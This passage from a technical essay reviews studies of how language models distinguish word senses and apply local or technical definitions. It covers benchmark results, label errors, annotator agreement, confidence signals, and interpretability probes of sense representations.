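In both tasks, a model's accuracy is the share of its answers that match human labels. If we leave out passage 5 for now and a model wrongly labels passage 4 "clinical", it has three of four labels right, or 75%. The four passages form six pairs, and the model gets two of them wrong (1 with 4, and 2 with 4), so its word-in-context accuracy is 67%. But a model that always answered "different" would score 83%, because only one pair matches. Accuracy therefore needs to be reported separately for matching and differing pairs. The equivalent shortcut in disambiguation, always choosing a word's most common sense, is right about 60% of the time on the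 main English test.

### Which task to use

Disambiguation is usually better for checking an argument, because testing a premise requires knowing which sense it uses, not just that two passages use different senses. Word-in-context comparison is useful before a sense inventory exists, and later for checking the inventory. If two occurrences have the same label but readers keep saying that they differ in meaning, the inventory may lack a sense.

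Models also compare two uses of a word more accurately when they have a list of its senses. In *WiC is Not WSD*, Zhou, Rezaee and colleagues (2026) tested six open models on 2,798 pairs of sentences containing words such as "bank" and "club". When the models explained their reasoning before answering, their average accuracy was 78.5% without the list and 84.9% with it. On pairs that depended on finer distinctions, the figures were 66.8% and 71.4% respectively. These results concern everyday ambiguity, and the models were much weaker than the best available in 2026.

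The same models averaged 92.7% when they chose a sense for only one sentence. Labeling errors on either sentence explain much of the gap between 92.7% and 84.9%, although Zhou and colleagues take it as a sign that comparison is harder in itself. With two possible senses, a model that labels each sentence correctly 93% of the time, with independent errors, will judge about 87% of pairs correctly, counting those where it gets both labels right or both wrong. One weak model, the smallest from Mistral, accounts for most of the rest of the gap. Its accuracy rose from 61.5% to 82.3% when it labeled each sentence separately and the experimenters compared the labels.

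The models' mistakes also leaned one way. Even with a list and an explanation, they recognised 95.4% of the differing pairs but only 73.8% of the matching ones. That matters for anyone who wants to use word-in-context to look for equivocation, because most pairs in a real document match. Kibria, Dipta and Adnan (2024), in *On Functional Competence of LLMs for Linguistic Disambiguation*, describe the "one sense per discourse" pattern: a medical journal that uses "viral" repeatedly will nearly always mean "caused by a virus". If 95 of 100 pairs in a report match, a model with the accuracy above would raise about 30 alarms, of which 5 would be genuine. (Assuming one sense per document would remove the false alarms, but it would also hide every equivocation.)

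Many of these false alarms come from overly fine distinctions. In one example, a model separated a social club from a club's decision-making body, although the human label for both was "organised group". When annotators reviewed 140 supposed errors on the finer pairs, they agreed with the model on 76. We can't say definitively whether two uses of a word share a sense until we decide how finely to divide its senses.

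The wording of the question can change that standard. Hayashi (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs' Capability to Identify Lexical Semantic Equivalence*, varied the adjective in the word-in-context question, using some for sameness, such as "the same", and some for difference, such as "different". A stricter word for sameness should lead a model to accept fewer pairs, so that a larger share of those it accepts are right but it misses more true matches. Hayashi tested both accuracy and whether the models followed the expected order, and GPT-4o did best. The test words were again everyday ones. A simple precaution is to ask about each pair both ways and treat the pair as unclear if the model says the meanings are both the same and different.

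### When the labels are worse than the models

In 2024, Kibria and colleagues found that four models, including ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro, often scored below 70% on disambiguation tests. A year later, GPT-4o matched the best specialised systems. It scored 82.5% on a sample of 400 items in *Do Large Language Models Understand Word Senses?* (2025), compared with 91.25% for a human expert.

By 2026 the leading models were accurate enough for mistakes in the human labels to matter. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) started with 4,917 items whose labels another team had already corrected in 2022. The senses came from WordNet, a large database of English word meanings. The researchers ran eight variants of GPT-5.5 and selected the 363 items where at least six disagreed with the label. Three professional lexicographers then independently chose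 a sense for each item without seeing the old label or the models' answers. A sense became the label if at least two lexicographers chose it. The review changed 211 labels and removed 56 items, including 27 that at least two lexicographers judged to have no answer and 29 for which all three gave different answers.

Philippov and colleagues tested 57 models. The table shows the percentage accuracy of some of them on the 4,861 remaining items. The three columns differ only in the labels used to score each model's answers.

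| System | Original labels | 2022 labels | 2026 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 85.4 | 91.8 | 95.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 85.6 | 91.9 | 95.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.2 | 92.1 | 94.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 76.2 | 81.0 | 82.7 |
| SANDWiCH, a specialised system | 86.6 | 86.1 | 85.2 |
| Most frequent sense | 58.9 | 61.3 | 61.6 |

SANDWiCH ranks first under the original labels but scores about ten points below the three leading models under the newest labels. The differences among those three are too small to rank them.

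The latest correction to the labels changed 190 of GPT-5.5's answers from wrong to right and only 5 from right to wrong. One of the corrected items is about companies that won stakes in "just two of the 10 auctioned fields". The old label was the farming sense, an enclosed piece of cleared land. All three lexicographers and all three leading models chose the sense that covers oil fields. The people who wrote the old label seem to have made a usual-sense error that the models avoided.

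If the new labels are right, a perfect system would have scored only 95.7% under the 2022 labels, and a system that had learned the errors in those labels could have scored higher. Once models get this close to a perfect system's score, a difference of a point or two may reflect the labels more than the models. Someone has to read the individual disagreements to find out whether the label or the model is wrong.

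Reviewing only the disagreements creates a bias, though. The lexicographers saw an item only if GPT-5.5's answer differed from its label, so they could correct mistakes that GPT-5.5 had avoided but not those it shared. The bias probably doesn't explain the whole improvement, since the score of Claude Fable 5, which came out after the screening, also rose 3.3 points with the new labels. But nobody has reviewed a random sample of the other 4,554 items. If annotators and models had both assigned a technical word its usual sense, the screening would have missed the error.

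### Errors that all the models share

Models can agree on a word's meaning and still be wrong, so their agreement is weak evidence. In one example, a news story described how an official had condensed a 180-page "negotiation text". Models from three companies, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5, all chose "a discussion intended to produce an agreement", which was also the old label. The three lexicographers all chose "the activity or business of negotiating". GPT-5.5 was inconsistent here, because the item could reach the lexicographers only if most GPT-5.5 variants had rejected the old label during screening. The two meanings are close, and few arguments would depend on the difference.

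Philippov and colleagues measured agreement with kappa (κ), which is 1 when two raters always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would predict. On the 307 reviewed items that stayed in the test, the average κ was 0.79 between two models, 0.60 between two lexicographers and 0.55 between a model and a lexicographer. Because the models agreed with one another more than with the lexicographers, a majority vote among three models is weaker evidence than three independent opinions.

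The experts often disagreed too, and all three chose the same sense for only 35.5% of the 363 items (κ = 0.54). These items were unusually hard, so agreement on ordinary ones should be higher. When the researchers merged WordNet's senses into broader ones, full agreement rose to 63.1% and κ to 0.74, and GPT-5.5's accuracy on the 307 items rose from 66.1% to 87.0%. Any merger turns some disagreements into agreements, so the researchers also merged senses at random into groups of the same sizes. This raised the leading models' accuracy by 9 to 10 points, about half as much as the real merger.

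Broader senses make equivocation harder to detect. One item came from a report of a court ruling, which said there was "no evidence the jury was driven by passion". Two lexicographers chose the everyday sense of "evidence", grounds for believing something. The third chose the legal sense, the means of proving a fact at trial, because the context was a ruling. The broader inventory merges the two senses, so the disagreement disappears. It would also hide the equivocation in this argument: there is evidence of a man's guilt (a rumour, say); a jury may consider the evidence; therefore, the jury may consider the rumour.

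### Technical senses

An accuracy of 95% on WordNet senses may not carry over to technical senses, partly because a general list often lacks them. One test item mentioned an "input field" for typing in mathematical functions. WordNet lists "input" as a component of production and as an electronic signal, but not as text typed into a computer. Two lexicographers declined to answer, and the item was removed from the test. For 57 of the 363 items, at least one reviewer found that no listed sense applied. The models always had to choose from the list, so the test did not measure whether they would notice that the right sense was missing.

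Tests within particular fields are scarcer, and most address a somewhat different problem. *Diagnosing our datasets* (2025) tests models on clinical abbreviations such as "PAC", which can stand for "post anesthesia care" or "picture archiving communication". On the unusual cases it tracked across model sizes, accuracy generally rose as Meta's LLaMA models grew from 7 to 65 billion parameters. The meanings of these abbreviations are technical but unrelated, and models generally find unrelated meanings easier to tell apart than related ones. A nearby mention of X-ray images would indicate which meaning of "PAC" is intended. Such a clue is harder to find for the two EU definitions of "consent", since both can apply to the same patient in the same trial.

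*Beyond frequency measures* (2026) asked experts and models whether terms in astrophysics and natural language processing had changed meaning over time. Pairs of models gave the same label 59% of the time in one field and 66% in the other, with κ of 0.40 and 0.48. The experts agreed with each other no more than they agreed with the models. The researchers concluded that the models' labels were informative but too unstable to replace human ones. But the experts disagreed with each other so often that their labels can't show whether a model is right in a disputed case.

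Legal research has concentrated on ordinary meaning, which American judges generally give a word unless the context points to a technical one. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) suggests that language models are suited to finding ordinary meanings because they learn from ordinary language. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) disputes this, and describes how Judge Kevin Newsom asked models for "the ordinary meaning of landscaping" in an insurance case. He quoted no passage, so the answers could not show whether a particular document used the word technically. *Speaking of Language* (2026) reports early results from other legal tests, in which the strongest models were less sensitive than smaller ones to how a question was framed. Their answers correlated somewhat with people's, but they still sometimes answered yes-or-no questions implausibly.

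An ordinary word such as "risk" can have several technical senses, and none of these studies tests whether a model can tell which one a specialist's sentence uses. Anyone who needs to know how well a model does this will first have to label some passages by sense.

### A labelling procedure

The following procedure adapts the lexicographers' instructions for two annotators and a word with technical senses.

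1. Collect the occurrences, each with about five sentences before it and one after, plus any definition the document gives. The extra text can settle the sense. In the lexicographers' test, "the study focuses on a microbe" could refer to research or to a paper, until the next sentence mentioned "the report".
2. Recruit one annotator from each community that uses the word, and give both the same sense inventory. Don't tell them which argument is under suspicion or what a model answered.
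3. Ask for one sense per occurrence, with a short reason. Annotators should choose "unclear" if the passage supports two listed senses equally well, and "not listed" if the meaning is clear but missing from the inventory. They should not choose "unclear" merely because two definitions are similar.
4. Calculate agreement before the annotators talk to each other.
5. Let them discuss the disagreements, with a third person if necessary, but keep the original labels and reasons.

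Suppose that two annotators label 100 occurrences of "significant", and that neither needs the usual sense or "not listed".

| | Doctor: statistical | Doctor: clinical | Doctor: unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Statistician: statistical** | 50 | 6 | 4 |
| **Statistician: clinical** | 4 | 20 | 1 |
| **Statistician: unclear** | 6 | 4 | 5 |

They agree on 50 + 20 + 5 = 75 occurrences. The statistician uses the three labels 60%, 25% and 15% of the time, and the doctor uses them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. If they had assigned labels at random at those rates, they would have agreed on 0.60 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.30 + 0.15 × 0.10 = 45% of occurrences. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, as a share of the most there could be:

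κ = (0.75 − 0.45) / (1 − 0.45) ≈ 0.55

Dropping the 20 occurrences that at least one annotator found unclear raises κ to about 0.71, with 87.5% agreement on the remaining 80. But it also removes any occurrence like passage 5, where the report's recommendation depends on which sense the author meant. The annotators should publish the results with and without the unclear occurrences, and state how many there were.

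A low κ can have several causes, and the annotators' written reasons help tell them apart. If the annotators keep confusing the same two senses, the definitions may need a clearer test case. If each annotator favours their own community's sense, the passages may mislead real readers in the same way, and rewriting the inventory won't help.

A model can then label the same occurrences with the same options, including "unclear" and "not listed". Its κ with each annotator is more informative than its accuracy against the final labels, because it can be compared with the κ between the annotators. If all three values are near 0.55, the model agrees with the specialists about as well as they agree with each other, and ranking two such models would mean little. Checking a random sample of the occurrences where the model and both annotators agree can also reveal errors, since all three may have missed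 a local definition elsewhere in the document.

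## Testing whether a model falls back on the usual meaning

Labelling shows which sense a word has in a passage, but not which sense a model used to answer a question about the passage. A more direct test uses a question whose answer depends on a local definition, meaning one specific to a document or community. The tester asks the question once without the definition and once with it, and changes nothing else.

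The distribution agreement described earlier, for example, limits "Trademarks" to the names in an exhibit. Under that definition, the distributor does not have to report a rival that trades under a confusingly similar name missing from the exhibit. GPT-5.6-terra, a model from OpenAI, got this wrong when Wu and Xiao showed it only the reporting clause, but got it right when they added the definition.

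Each question has four possible outcomes.

| Without the definition | With the definition | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | The model lacked the definition |
| Right | Wrong | The definition misled the model |
| Wrong | Wrong | The definition does not settle the question, the model misapplied it, or the answer key is wrong |
| Right | Right | The model did not need the definition, or guessed well |

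A usual-sense error would produce the first outcome, but other causes can too. If a contract defines "Territory" as Spain and Portugal, a model that wrongly includes France lacked a fact rather than misread the word. Wu and Xiao draw this distinction but did not sort their questions by it. Testers can do better by writing one answer option that follows from the word's usual sense and counting how many of the wrong answers are that option.

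The test measures usual-sense errors, which are a likely source of equivocation but not equivocation itself. Consider this argument:

1. The distributor must report unauthorised use of the Trademarks.
2. Trading under a confusingly similar name is an unauthorised use of the trademarks.
3. Therefore the distributor must report the similar name.

The contract supports the first premise only if the word has the contract's narrow meaning, and the second premise is true only if the word has its broader, usual meaning. A system that applies the definition in one step but not the other could easily produce this argument. A model that uses the broad meaning throughout would reach the same conclusion without switching senses, so a wrong answer to a single question isn't enough to determine which error occurred.

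### Familiar words cause more errors than invented ones

Wu and Xiao wrote four sets of four-option multiple-choice questions. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6-terra and later GPT-6-astra, and two versions of DeepSeek's Flash model. Language models drafted most of the questions and answer keys, so the researchers had two models check 20 keys from each set against the source.

| Question set | Questions | Keys that both checkers supported |
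|---|---|---|
| Invented vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group | 761 | 18 of 20 |
| Commercial contracts | 1,500 | 13 of 20 |
| Glossaries of 35 Reddit communities | 1,391 | 3 of 20 |
| Documentation of a cryptocurrency exchange | 379 | 5 of 20 |

An unsupported answer key may still be correct. For 14 of the 20 Reddit questions, neither checker found enough evidence for any single answer. One of the researchers also reviewed 27 questions, 17 of them chosen because the checkers had disagreed, and judged 14 of the 27 invalid or unsupported. Removing these questions barely changed how well the study's scores predicted errors, but most of the other answer keys remain unreviewed. Wu and Xiao treat the Reddit and exchange results as exploratory, and the first two sets deserve most of the weight.

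The invented vocabularies are the least realistic of the sets, but they allow the best comparison. Before generating any text, Wu and Xiao assigned each term to one of three classes: common words with a new meaning, made-up words, and words in their usual sense. The table shows how often two models answered the same 456 questions incorrectly when given no definitions. Random guessing would give an error rate of 75%.

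| Class of word | Questions | DeepSeek V4 Flash errors | GPT-6-astra errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redefined common words | 156 | 69 (44.2%) | 57 (36.5%) |
| Invented words | 158 | 40 (25.3%) | 20 (12.7%) |
| Usual-sense words | 142 | 21 (14.8%) | 6 (4.2%) |

The last row roughly shows how hard the questions are when no word has a special meaning. Error rates on redefined words were 29 and 32 points higher than in that row. The comparison with invented words is more informative, because the models had no definition in either case. They interpreted invented words correctly more often than redefined ones, so a word seems to be harder to interpret when it has a misleading usual meaning than when it has no known meaning.

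A more capable model helped least with redefined words. GPT-6-astra made 71% fewer errors than DeepSeek V4 Flash on usual-sense words and 50% fewer on invented words, but only 17% fewer on redefined words. Redefined words therefore accounted for 53% of DeepSeek's errors and 69% of GPT-6-astra's. The comparison covers only two models, and the smallest group has six errors, but the result makes sense because greater ability does not give a model a definition that appears elsewhere.

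The 44% figure is probably too high. DeepSeek V4 Flash got 99 of another 305 questions about redefined words wrong, which lowers its overall error rate on such words to 36%. On Reddit, GPT-6-astra did almost as well on glossary terms (14.8% wrong) as on ordinary words from the same communities (14.3%), while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash got 34.3% and 23.5% wrong. GPT-6-astra may already know much of the slang, but it is hard to be sure because so many of the answer keys are doubtful.

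Asking a second model offers limited protection. On the invented vocabularies, DeepSeek V4 Flash also missed 78% of the items that GPT-6-astra missed, compared with the 29% expected if their errors were independent.

### Confidence as a warning sign

If a model became less confident whenever it lacked a definition, a system could look one up only when necessary. Wu and Xiao tested whether this happens with DeepSeek V4 Flash, using all 761 questions about the invented vocabularies. They collected one answer to each question with the randomness in the model's output turned off, then ten more with it on. They call an error stable if the model gives the same wrong answer every time.

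The first answer was wrong on 229 questions, and on 93 of these (41%) all ten later answers repeated the mistake. This share was 44% for redefined words, 30% for invented words and 33% for usual-sense words. A majority vote of the ten answers failed to correct 65% of the errors on redefined words, compared with 43% for usual-sense words.

On another 61 of the 229 questions, all ten later answers were correct. This is odd, because a model that gives the same answer ten times in a row should rarely have chosen a different one first. The two runs may have differed in some other way, so the 41% is best treated as approximate.

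Wu and Xiao then used AUROC to measure how well two warning signs, disagreement among the ten answers and low stated confidence, separated wrong answers from right ones. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a stronger warning sign than a randomly chosen right one. A perfect sign scores 1 and a useless one scores 0.5. These results cover the 456 questions from the earlier table.

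| Class of word | Disagreement among answers | Low stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Redefined common words | 0.557 | 0.463 |
| Invented words | 0.641 | 0.715 |
| Usual-sense words | 0.603 | 0.644 |

For redefined words, the 95% confidence intervals of both figures include 0.5, so both signs may be uninformative. This is probably because the usual sense of a word often fits the passage well, as it does with "Trademarks", so nothing in the passage lowers a model's confidence. Stated confidence works best for invented words, perhaps because they look unfamiliar.

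A model's confidence is a better guide to whether its answer is right once the model has the definition. Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe AI, reports a confidence score with each answer. Without definitions, the score had an AUROC between 0.64 and 0.66 on questions about the invented vocabularies, Reddit and contracts. With definitions that a model had drafted from the source, the AUROC rose to between 0.79 and 0.87. The definitions also changed which questions Jev got wrong, so the comparison isn't clean, but the rise is consistent with low confidence reflecting trouble in applying a definition rather than the lack of one. Confidence may not reveal that a definition is wrong, however. *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) found that supplying a wrong definition changed models' labels without lowering their stated confidence.

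### Which definitions repair the errors

Since the model's output gives so little warning, the definition has to come from somewhere else. Wu and Xiao compared three versions of it on the 761 questions: the original wording, a paraphrase that a model drafted from the source, and an explanation by DeepSeek V4 Flash, which was told the word's field but not shown the source.

| Text supplied | Accuracy | Errors fixed | Correct answers made wrong |
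|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.9% | – | – |
| Source definition | 96.6% | 209 | 6 |
| Paraphrase of the source | 94.9% | 196 | 6 |
| The model's own definition | 70.8% | 86 | 79 |

Part of the improvement could have come from matching words. A rule that picks the option sharing the most words with the paraphrase was right on 69% of the 456 shared questions, compared with 7% when Wu and Xiao shuffled the paraphrases among the terms. But on 180 questions where none of the three texts gave this kind of clue, the source definition raised accuracy from 61.7% to 91.1%, while the model's own definition lowered it from 61.7% to 54.4%.

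The model's own definitions were unlikely to work, because Wu and Xiao had made up the local meanings. Reddit slang is a fairer test, since it may have appeared in the model's training data. On the slang too, the model's own definitions fixed 82 errors but made 117 correct answers wrong, although the doubtful answer keys weaken this result. Telling a model to define its terms before it answers may reveal its assumptions, but won't give it a meaning found only in the document.

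Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, studied actual technical senses. They took 4,618 definitions from an international standard for software and systems vocabulary and made an altered version of each by deleting a phrase or replacing words with related ones. Models then judged whether each definition was correct.

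Claude Opus 4.6 accepted 74.6% of the correct definitions and rejected 63.0% of the altered ones. The other five set-ups, which used models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, accepted 16% to 38% of the correct definitions and rejected 90% to 96% of the altered ones. A model that rejected every definition would average 50% across the two rates. The six set-ups averaged 56% to 69%, so most of their success with altered definitions came from a general tendency to reject definitions.

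The low acceptance rates may be due to the prompt rather than to a lack of understanding. The prompt printed in the paper has a slot for the definition but none for the term. The standard's entry for "hyperparameter", for example, describes a variable that sets a neural network's structure and the way it learns. A model that sees only that description has to guess which term it defines, and might reasonably call it incorrect. If the experimenters used the prompt as printed, those rates are weak evidence of what the models know.

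One of the errors matters to anyone who asks a model to check a sense inventory. In standby redundancy, spare parts stay idle until a primary part fails. GPT-5.2 accepted an altered definition that omitted the primary part, and restored the missing detail in its explanation. Readers who already know a term can overlook a gap in its definition in the same way.

Ejaz and colleagues recommend writing important definitions into the prompt. They did not test whether this helps, but Wu and Xiao's results suggest that it does. The original wording is the safest choice. On Reddit, it raised accuracy from 65.7% to 93.2%, while a paraphrase raised it only to 79.0% and made 58 correct answers wrong instead of 9. (The question writers had seen the original entries, which may have given those an advantage.)

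### Definitions in contracts

Supplying the contract's definition fixed a smaller share of errors in the set of 1,500 contract questions. It raised GPT-5.6-terra's accuracy from 78.7% to 84.0%, fixing 163 of the 320 errors but making 83 correct answers wrong.

Definitions in contracts often refer to other parts of the document, which may be missing. One answer depended on a redacted exhibit. A model that sorted the 157 remaining errors attributed 53 to falling back on the usual meaning, 39 to faulty questions and 35 to missing links to other information. The rest had minor causes or no label. Nobody has confirmed these labels, so they are at most possible causes.

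A second set of 671 contract questions gave a very different result. Accuracy rose from 77.2% to 98.2% with the original wording, and to 90.3% with a paraphrase. The researchers built these questions around the definitions, whereas each question in the larger set came from a definition and a clause that used the term. Questions in the larger set probably depend more often on something besides the definition, and contract language itself doesn't seem to be the obstacle.

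Systems that search long documents can get much of the benefit simply by giving the model the definition of every defined term the software detects. In a test with 1,200 contract questions, this raised accuracy from 82.1% with the search extracts alone to 88.2%. Adding a glossary of up to 30 entries instead raised it to 87.6%. A glossary can also lead a model to apply a special sense where the writer meant the usual one. Wu and Xiao found that stating where each definition applies reduced some of these mistakes.

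### Following a definition that the prompt states

A definition can correct an error only if the model uses it. Researchers have tested separately whether models use the definitions they are given, mostly with deliberately strange ones. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) includes 1,244 such items in a collection of tasks on which larger models did worse than smaller ones. A typical item redefines π as 462 and asks for its first digit, with 4 and 3 as the options. The new definition gives 4 and the usual meaning gives 3, so a wrong answer is direct evidence that the model fell back on what it already knew. People agreed with the answer key on every item in a sample, but the largest model in each series tested did worse than the smallest.

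By 2026 this was no longer a general weakness of large models. On the same items, Wu and Xiao found that GPT-6-astra followed the stated definition 99.8% of the time and GPT-5.6-terra 95.0%. Without the redefinition, both gave the conventional answer about 98% of the time. The main difficulty for these two models is therefore detecting that a local definition exists.

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash followed only 63.0% of the redefinitions, but it answered 93% of the Reddit glossary questions correctly when given the community's own entry. A real definition usually fits the way its community writes, whereas π = 462 conflicts with almost all of a model's training data. A model that doesn't follow an absurd definition may therefore still follow a plausible one.

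Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls of Scale*, made the task harder by giving 19 models new values for physical and mathematical constants, or telling them to treat one constant as another. They called a response anchored if it would have been correct before the change but was wrong after it. When they swapped very different constants and asked their hardest questions, the share of anchored responses rose with the size of Meta's Llama models, from 20% at 8 billion parameters to 33% at 70 billion and 53% at 405 billion. With multiple-choice answers, the shares were 20%, 73% and 93%.

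These results are weaker evidence than they appear. Each percentage comes from one question for each of 15 constants, so 53% is 8 responses. A model also can't give an anchored response unless it knows the original answer, so larger models have more opportunities to give one. That can't fully explain the results, because the 405-billion-parameter model knew slightly fewer of the original answers than the 70-billion-parameter one.

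Some of the questions are also flawed. One redefines π and then asks for the surface area of the Earth. Giving a symbol a new value does not change the size of the planet, and the question itself doesn't contain the symbol. Stringli and colleagues count the real area as a failure to follow the redefinition, but that answer could equally reflect a reasonable reading of how far the redefinition extends. A tester should use questions that contain the defined word and depend clearly on its new sense.

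A model may follow a definition at first but follow it less reliably later in the text. *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* tested one model on 870 pairs of everyday words. Telling the model to use one word in place of another raised the average probability of the substitute from about 0% to 59%. When the model was told to use "letter" in place of "mouse", an ordinary use of "mouse" reversed its preference for "letter", while an ordinary use of "letter" only weakened that preference. Because the experiment covered only everyday words and one model, the size of the effect in contracts is unknown.

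### How common these errors are

Wu and Xiao drafted 6,529 contract questions and estimated that GPT-5.6-terra would get 13.2% of them wrong without definitions. They wrote the questions to test the limits of defined terms, so this figure doesn't estimate how often the model misreads contracts in practice. On two public contract benchmarks, definitions changed the score for finding relevant clauses by at most 0.3 points, and accuracy in judging whether a contract supports a statement by at most 1.1 points. Finding a clause doesn't usually require deciding whether a borderline case falls under a defined term.

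The multiple-choice format also kept the model from asking for the definition, searching the rest of the contract, or declining to answer, which it might be able to do in real use. A system that can open the full document might find the definition, though something would have to prompt it to look.

Anyone who wants to test a model on their own documents has to find questions that are likely to expose an error. Wu and Xiao used a small open model, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, to rank candidates by

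R = 1 − p,

where p is the probability that the small model assigns to the correct option without seeing the definition. They divided the contract questions into five groups by score. GPT-5.6-terra got 1.0% wrong in the lowest group and 52.3% in the highest. The top two groups held 23% of the questions and about 66% of the estimated errors, so a reviewer who started there would find most of the errors fairly quickly.

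The score requires an answer key, so it can't flag mistakes in live use. It also ranked DeepSeek V4 Flash's errors better on words used in their usual sense (AUROC 0.92) than on redefined words (0.80), so it finds difficult questions of every kind. The tester still has to ask each question with and without the definition to see whether it makes the difference.

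## Looking for word meanings inside the model

The tests in the previous section infer which sense a model used from its answer to a question written for that purpose. Writing such a question for every occurrence of "significant" in a long argument would be impractical. But a model computes internal numbers at each occurrence, and anyone with access to its internals can record them. If those numbers differ reliably between senses, software could track a word through an argument and flag where its sense changes. The main studies of such differences use everyday words, such as "bank" and "lamb", in short sentences, so they are not direct evidence about technical meanings.

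### How context changes a word's state

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each token starts with a list of numbers that is the same wherever the token appears, so "bank" starts out the same in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans. The list then passes through a series of layers, and each layer adds to it:

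state after the layer = state before the layer + attention output + MLP output

Researchers call this running total the residual stream.

The attention output brings in information from other tokens through several attention heads in each layer. At each token, a head divides its attention among the tokens available to it and copies information from each in proportion to the attention it receives. In "marinated lamb", a head that gives "marinated" 80% of its attention at "lamb" mostly adds information about "marinated" to the state of "lamb". The MLP (multilayer perceptron) output comes from simple units called neurons, which process each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts the state at a token into a probability for every possible next token.

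In models that generate text, the internal state at a token usually reflects only that token and the ones before it. This makes technical senses harder to detect, because the clue to a word's sense often comes after the word. In "The drug produced a significant reduction (p = 0.018)", the state at the end of the sentence can reflect the p-value, but the state at "significant" cannot. BERT, which Lucy and Bamman used to cluster word uses, draws on the text on both sides of a word.

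### Similar states can lead to different predictions

In *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026) followed ambiguous words through three models. For each model, they used 156 to 167 sentence pairs for homonyms such as "bank", and 86 to 94 for words that have gained a newer, related sense, such as "mouse" and "cloud". The second group is closer to words with several technical meanings, although a rodent and a computer device are much easier to tell apart than two legal definitions of consent.

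The table gives the typical cosine distance between a homonym's two states (the mean for GPT-2 Small and the median for the other two models). Cosine distance is 0 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they are opposite.

| Model | Layers | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 12 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
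| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.42 |

In all three models, the states were furthest apart in the middle layers and then moved closer together, although in Qwen the distance rose again to 0.50 in the last layer. The newer senses followed much the same pattern.

Scott and colleagues also used the logit lens, which applies the model's final conversion step to the state from an earlier layer to show roughly what the model would predict if it stopped there. The difference between the predictions for the two sentences grew through the network and was largest in the late layers, even though the states were becoming more alike there. Part of this growth may reflect rising confidence, because two confident predictions can differ far more than two vague ones.

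A made-up example shows how similar states can produce different predictions. Suppose a state has only two numbers, and "bank" has the state (10, 1) in a sentence about rivers and (10, −1) in one about money. The two states are nearly identical by cosine distance, which is 1 − 99/101 ≈ 0.02. To predict the next word, the model multiplies the second number by 5 to score "erosion" and by −5 to score "loan". The scores are then 5 and −5 after the river sentence, and −5 and 5 after the money sentence. If these were the only two options, the probability of "erosion" would be above 99.99% in the first case and below 0.01% in the second. The cosine distance is small because both states share a large first number, but that number has no effect on the prediction.

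To test whether the late-layer states affect the output, Scott and colleagues used activation patching. They ran the model on one sentence, saved the word's state after one layer, and substituted it for the corresponding state while the model processed the other sentence. The remaining layers then ran as usual. In Qwen, when homonym states were swapped in the late layers, the predictions shared 95% of their top ten tokens with those for the sentence the state came from. The figure was 66% to 69% for the middle layers and 23% to 24% for the early ones.

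The 95% is less impressive than it sounds, because a model calculates the prediction at a token from the state at that token. A swap after the last layer would always carry over the whole prediction, and a swap slightly earlier leaves little chance for anything to change. The middle-layer figure is more informative, because dozens of layers still had to run after the swap. The experiment still supports the practical lesson that a small distance between two late-layer states doesn't show that the model is treating two uses of a word alike.

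This may explain a 2024 result cited by Scott and colleagues, in which models' ratings of the similarity between two uses of a word matched human ratings moderately well but correlated only weakly with the distances between the models' embeddings. It also affects search software that compares late-layer embeddings, although such software often averages over a whole passage and Scott and colleagues did not test it.

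One weakness of the researchers' sentence pairs is that the two sentences usually differ in more than the sense of one word. As a check, the researchers compared Llama's homonym distances with those for "cat" in "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". The homonym distances were more than twice as large in every group of layers, so word order alone can't explain them. But a difference in topic might, and this check doesn't rule that out because the two cat sentences contain the same words. A better comparison would use the same word in the same sense in two sentences on unrelated topics.

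Second, some sentence pairs differ only after the ambiguous word. The published list includes "I need a pen for writing" and "I need a pen for pigs". These models process text from left to right, so the state at "pen" must be identical in both sentences. The pair still passed a check that the two predictions differed, presumably because the check used a later token. The effect of such pairs on the averages is unclear.

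In a third experiment, Scott and colleagues replaced the residual stream with zeros at one layer at a time. In GPT-2 and Qwen, doing this at an early layer removed nearly all the difference between a word's two states and between its two predictions, while doing it at a late layer removed much less. In Llama, the difference between the states fell by at most about 14% on average, but the difference between the predictions fell by 95% to 100%. The residual stream combines the outputs of all the earlier layers, so these figures don't isolate what a single layer contributes. They suggest that a layer that works well for detecting senses in one model may not work well in another.

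### Attention heads that connect a word to its clue

Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, looked for the attention heads that bring in the information needed to tell senses apart. They used Pythia, a family of open models whose developers released copies saved throughout training. For each of their 504 sentence pairs, such as "She liked the marinated lamb" and "She liked the friendly lamb", people had already rated how closely the noun's two uses were related.

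The distance between a noun's two states explained 15% of the variation in these ratings for a model with 14 million parameters and 52% for one with 410 million. The best model, with 6.9 billion, reached 60%, close to the human benchmark of 64%. In the 410-million-parameter model, distances in the last layer matched the ratings best. Late-layer distances can therefore be useful, though a small distance is weak evidence.

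In the smallest model, one head in the third layer gave the clue ("marinated") an average of 76% of its attention when processing the noun. Attention to the clue rose sharply between training steps 1,000 and 2,000, around when the model's distances began to match human ratings.

But the head was mostly attending to whatever word came just before the noun. When Rivière and Trott changed the phrase to "friendly sort of lamb", most of its attention moved to "of". A neighbouring head still attended to "friendly". When the clue was a verb, as in "He swung the bat", mostly different heads responded. The 410-million-parameter model had several heads that attended to the clue in all these cases.

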